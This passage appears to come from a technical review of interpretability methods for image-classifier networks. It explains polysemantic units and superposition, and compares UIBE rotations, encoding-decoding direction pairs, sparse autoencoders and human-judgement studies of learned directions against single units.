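No single label fits some units, such as the one that responded to both mushrooms and water towers in a self-supervised ResNet50. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to many unrelated things. The unit that seemed to detect vertical rails would not qualify, because the things that activate it look alike. If many units are polysemantic, labels for single units describe a network badly, and other directions might do better. Since 2023, researchers have searched for such directions without concept labels and compared them with the original units.

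### Why a unit can respond to unrelated things

The concept directions may not line up with the units. If a bed produces the activations (2, 1) and a lamp produces (1, 2), both units respond to both objects, even though the layer has enough units to give each object its own. A different pair of axes would separate the two objects.

*Superposition* is harder to undo, because the layer represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent beds, lamps and dogs. Each concept has a direction of length 1, and its detector fires if the activation along this direction exceeds 0.85.

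| Present at this position | Activations | Along "bed" (1, 0) | Along "lamp" (0, 1) | Along "dog" (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| lamp | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| dog | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| bed and lamp | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Unit 1 responds to beds and dogs, and unit 2 to lamps and dogs. The detectors still make only one kind of error, which occurs when a bed and a lamp together set off the dog detector and there is no dog. If each concept appears independently at 1% of positions, about 1% of the dog detector's detections are false, rising to 17% if each appears at 30% of positions.

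Superposition therefore works best when concepts are rare and the network can tolerate some errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same two conditions and adds that frequent concepts may need cleaner directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions represented more than two of them only when the features were sparse.

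A plane has only two axes, so no rotation can line up all three directions in the example with axes. Describing such a layer takes an *overcomplete* set, one with more directions than the layer has units. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic units alone do not prove superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that accidental overlaps in a network's random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when units outnumber features.

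### Searching for a better rotation

*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) starts from the observation that each grid position shows only a few concepts. On the door of a red car, detectors for "car" and "red" should fire, but those for "plane", "sky" and "white" should not. With the right axes, most detectors should therefore be inactive at any position.

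Their method, UIBE, gives each axis w_i a detector

y_i = σ((w_i·a − b_i) / M_i)

where b_i is a threshold and M_i sets how gradually the detector switches from 0 to 1. UIBE starts from the unit axes and rotates them to reduce four penalties. The sparsity penalty is the entropy of the detector values after dividing them by their sum. Two detectors with the values (0.9, 0.9) have an entropy of 1 bit, and the values (0.99, 0.01) have 0.08 bits. But (0.0099, 0.0001) also has 0.08 bits, although neither detector fires, because entropy depends only on the proportions. UIBE therefore adds a confidence penalty, −Σ q_i log₂ y_i, where q_i is detector i's share of the sum. It is 0.08 for (0.99, 0.01) but 6.7 for (0.0099, 0.0001). The other two penalties discourage narrow margins and detectors that fire almost nowhere.

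Network Dissection then names the axes, using one part of Broden to choose the labels and another to score them. Doumanoglou and colleagues define two scores as areas under curves, but both reduce to sums. The first adds the IoU of every detector, and the second adds only the IoU of the best detector for each label.

A follow-up by Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens (2024), *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, adds a penalty that links the axes to the network's predictions. The method shifts the activations until no detector fires, and requires the class prediction to become as uncertain as possible. The table compares both versions with the original units of three convolutional networks. The last column counts the distinct labels in each category that passed Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, and sums those counts.

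| Network and training data | Axes | Total IoU | Total IoU, each label once | Distinct labels above 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, scenes | units | 35.5 | 18.3 | 201 |
| | UIBE | 60.9 | 28.4 | 201 |
| | UIBE with prediction penalty | 69.4 | 31.5 | 221 |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation, ImageNet | units | 34.7 | 11.9 | – |
| | UIBE | 47.6 | 11.7 | – |
| | UIBE with prediction penalty | 49.0 | 12.1 | – |
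| ResNet50, actions in videos | units | 90.8 | 16.2 | 197 |
| | UIBE | 124.7 | 18.5 | 203 |
| | UIBE with prediction penalty | 131.7 | 26.9 | 250 |

UIBE raised total IoU by between 37% and 72%, but its axes matched the same number of distinct concepts as the units did in ResNet18, and slightly fewer in VGG16. The rotation mostly produced better detectors for a similar number of concepts. The prediction penalty helped most in ResNet50, where the number of distinct action concepts rose from 73 to 120. The researchers tuned the penalty weights using concept labels on the other two networks, so only the ResNet50 result shows how the method performs on a network whose labels weren't used for tuning.

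Part of the gain in IoU may come from the thresholds, because UIBE fitted its thresholds to the data while the units used Network Dissection's fixed threshold of 0.5%. Fitting thresholds for the units as well would show how much of the gain comes from the rotation.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared UIBE with IBD, using only objects and parts. UIBE had the higher total IoU in both ResNet18 and VGG16, but IBD did better when each label was counted once. This is partly because IBD learns one direction for each of 660 concepts, while UIBE has 512 axes and may use several for the same concept. The researchers suggest that a single direction may not capture all the ways a concept can look, which is also the argument for concept subspaces.

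They require perpendicular axes because if the directions for "car" and "red" overlapped, every car would raise the detector's score for "red". They concede that this requirement doesn't suit related concepts such as "car" and "car wheel". To support it, they report that IBD's concept vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an average angle of 85.7° in ResNet18 and 88.2° in VGG16. This is weak evidence, because random directions in a layer of this size are nearly perpendicular too. The closest pair of concept vectors in ResNet18 was only 45.5° apart.

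### Learning the encoding directions as well

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas drop the requirement of perpendicular axes and learn two directions per concept, a decoding direction to detect the concept and an encoding direction along which the concept varies. They estimate the encoding direction with Pahde and colleagues' formula, but only from positions where the detector fires. For example, positions that show a car rarely show a tree, so an estimate that compared them with all other positions would mix the presence of cars with the absence of trees.

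Another penalty pushes each decoding direction to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of all other concepts, so that a stronger "pillow" signal does not raise the reading for "bed". In a synthetic test with three concepts and eight dimensions, the method recovered the true directions. Without this penalty, the typical error in a concept's estimated strength rose from 0.06 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 5.

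The pairs also make it possible to divide the class score differently than IBD does. Multiplying the class weight vector by the encoding direction gives the change in score per unit of the concept, and the decoding direction measures how much of the concept a position contains compared with a neutral baseline. IBD uses the decoding direction for both purposes. This method still leaves an unexplained residual and a correction for imperfect training.

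The researchers tested the method on five convolutional networks. The table gives results for the version that matched concepts best in most tests, using as many directions as units. Precision is the share of a detector's positive results that are correct for its label. Influence, which has a maximum of 1, measures how consistently a change along the direction raises or lowers the class probabilities.

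| Network | Precision, units | Precision, learned | Total IoU with each label once, units | The same, learned | Influence, units | Influence, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, scenes | 0.69 | 0.82 | 18.7 | 37.8 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 0.56 | 0.74 | 7.1 | 19.1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.85 | 14.3 | 32.1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.61 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
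| ResNet50, actions | 0.47 | 0.72 | 16.6 | 33.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The learned directions were more precise in every network, though only slightly in VGG16. In ResNet18 they were barely more complete. A learned detector found on average 21% of the positions that show its concept, compared with 20% for a unit. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the learned directions sometimes had less influence because a purer concept is relevant to fewer classes. The influence score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it can't be used to tell which set of directions accounts for more of the predictions.

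The same experiments also provide evidence for the units. PCA is also a rotation, but in ResNet18 its axes had a precision of only 0.25 and matched 63 distinct labels, compared with 204 for the units. The units therefore match concepts better than both the directions of greatest variation and the random mixtures that Bau and colleagues tested. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the activations as sums of non-negative multiples of non-negative directions, did about as well as the units in ResNet18, with a precision of 0.67 for 448 directions.

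### Sparse autoencoders

UIBE, the encoding-decoding pairs, PCA and NMF all used at most as many directions as the layer has units, so they could not fully separate concepts in superposition. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can learn an overcomplete set. It is a small network trained to reproduce another network's activation vectors from only a few active directions:

z = TopK(W·a + c), â = D·z + b

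The encoder multiplies the activation vector a by the matrix W, adds the constants c, keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its direction in the *dictionary*, the columns of D, then adds the results and a constant vector b to get the reconstruction â. Training minimises the squared length of the reconstruction error, e = a − â. Some SAEs limit the number of active directions with a penalty or a threshold instead of a fixed K.

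The three directions for "bed", "lamp" and "dog" can serve as the dictionary, without the constants. If K is 1, the best reconstruction of a = (2, 1) uses "dog" with the value 2.12, which gives (1.5, 1.5) and leaves an error of (0.5, −0.5). If K is 2, more than one reconstruction is exact: 2 times "bed" plus 1 times "lamp", or 1 times "bed" plus 1.41 times "dog". The error is zero in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell which objects are in the picture.

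If a linear layer with the class weight vector (3, 1) follows, the score is 7. With K = 1, "dog" contributes 6 points and the error contributes 1, so the parts add up exactly, as they do in IBD. But IBD's residual is part of a class weight vector, so it depends on the class and not the picture, while an SAE's error is part of an activation vector and changes with the picture. The error is the same for every class, but its effect on the score depends on the class weights. For a class with the weights (1, 1), the error in the example would contribute nothing.

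An SAE that reproduces 95% of the squared length of the activations does not necessarily explain 95% of a class score. Its error also does not measure what human concepts leave unexplained, because the SAE is trained without labels and can reduce the error using directions that nobody can name. Only labelled directions can reduce IBD's residual.

Rotating the axes of ELUDE's subspace does not change the method's objective, but rotating a sparse code usually makes it less sparse, so SAE directions are less arbitrary than ELUDE's axes. Different dictionaries can still be almost equally good. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared five dictionary methods on four vision models, at five levels of sparsity each. Small changes in the training data led to significantly different SAE dictionaries. Older dictionary methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations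 less accurately.

To make SAEs more stable, Fel and colleagues require each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For example, if the data consisted only of (2, 0) and (0, 2), a direction could be (1, 1) but not (3, −1). This constraint reduces the instability, and developers can add it to any existing SAE.

Instability is a practical problem because a name found for a direction in one dictionary may not apply in the next. Single units are fixed once the network is trained, although their labels can still change with the probe dataset. But stability alone doesn't make a direction meaningful. PCA gives the same axes, up to sign, every time it is run on the same data, and those axes matched concepts far less well than the units did.

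### Comparisons by people

In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues asked whether people find learned directions clearer than single units. They needed stronger evidence than an earlier study on language models, in which one of its own researchers scored 162 features. The revised paper, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), is based on three experiments with 481 recruits, 392 of whom successfully completed the task.

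The experiment used 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet50. For each unit, the researchers took the 300 pictures that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to find ten directions in the activations. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with units or all with learned directions. A trial showed nine pictures with high activation, nine with low activation and two new ones, and the participant chose which new picture belonged with the high-activation group. Guessing would be right half the time.

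In the first experiment, participants could sometimes succeed by recognising the category. If all the high-activation pictures showed monkeys and none of the others did, participants could choose the monkey. The later experiments therefore took the low-activation pictures from the same or related categories where possible. Colin and colleagues say this only partly solved the problem.

| Experiment | Correct with learned directions | Correct with units |
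|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1.5 points, and the difference was significant in all three experiments. The advantage of learned directions in ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points when the categories matched, so category-based shortcuts probably do not explain it. However, Zimmermann and colleagues had found 83.0% for ResNet50 units on the same task, which is as high as the result for learned directions in the first experiment. Comparisons between studies are therefore less reliable than those within one.

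The design favours the learned directions in one respect. Each direction represents the most common theme among a single unit's strongest pictures, so its pictures should look more alike than the unit's own, which may contain several themes. The experiments show that separating these themes makes the pictures easier to understand, but not that a dictionary for a whole layer would be clearer than the layer's units, which Colin and colleagues leave to future work. In tests by Doumanoglou and colleagues, NMF on a whole layer of ResNet18 matched labelled concepts no better than the units did.

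The 2024 version also reported that the network relied significantly more on the learned directions than on units. After the revision, this was no longer true of ResNet50, where removing a learned direction and removing the matching unit had similar effects on the class score. In VGG16, the learned directions mattered slightly more.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that the advantage of learned directions grows in deeper layers. Performance with directions correlated with depth (0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while the correlations for units (0.09 and 0.24) were not significant after correction for multiple tests. But with fewer than 80 matched pairs per network, the differences between these correlations could be due to chance.

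Colin and colleagues measured axis alignment with an index that is 1 for a single unit and 0 for equal weights on all units. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 units, a direction with equal weights on 195 units and zero on the rest would score 0.40, so most learned directions were far from any single unit. They interpret ResNet50's lower average as a sign of more superposition, but rotating concept directions away from the units would also lower the index, even without superposition.

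The lower alignment fits the other results. When people judged them, learned directions had a smaller advantage over single units in VGG16 than in ResNet50. VGG16 also had the smallest gains in precision and in distinct concepts in the work of Doumanoglou and colleagues. The loss from labelling single units therefore seems to depend on the network. The choice between units and directions also affects comparisons between networks. People found ResNet50 clearer than VGG16 when they saw learned directions, but not when they saw units.

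Both of these human comparisons used convolutional networks. Newer experiments by members of the same group include vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another instead of sliding filters over the picture. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), people were asked to predict where an SAE direction would be active in a new picture. Directions from self-supervised and foundation models were consistently harder to predict than those from supervised transformers. The study compared networks, so it doesn't show whether SAE directions in transformers are clearer than units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether people can accurately describe what a direction represents, which choosing between two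 pictures does not require.
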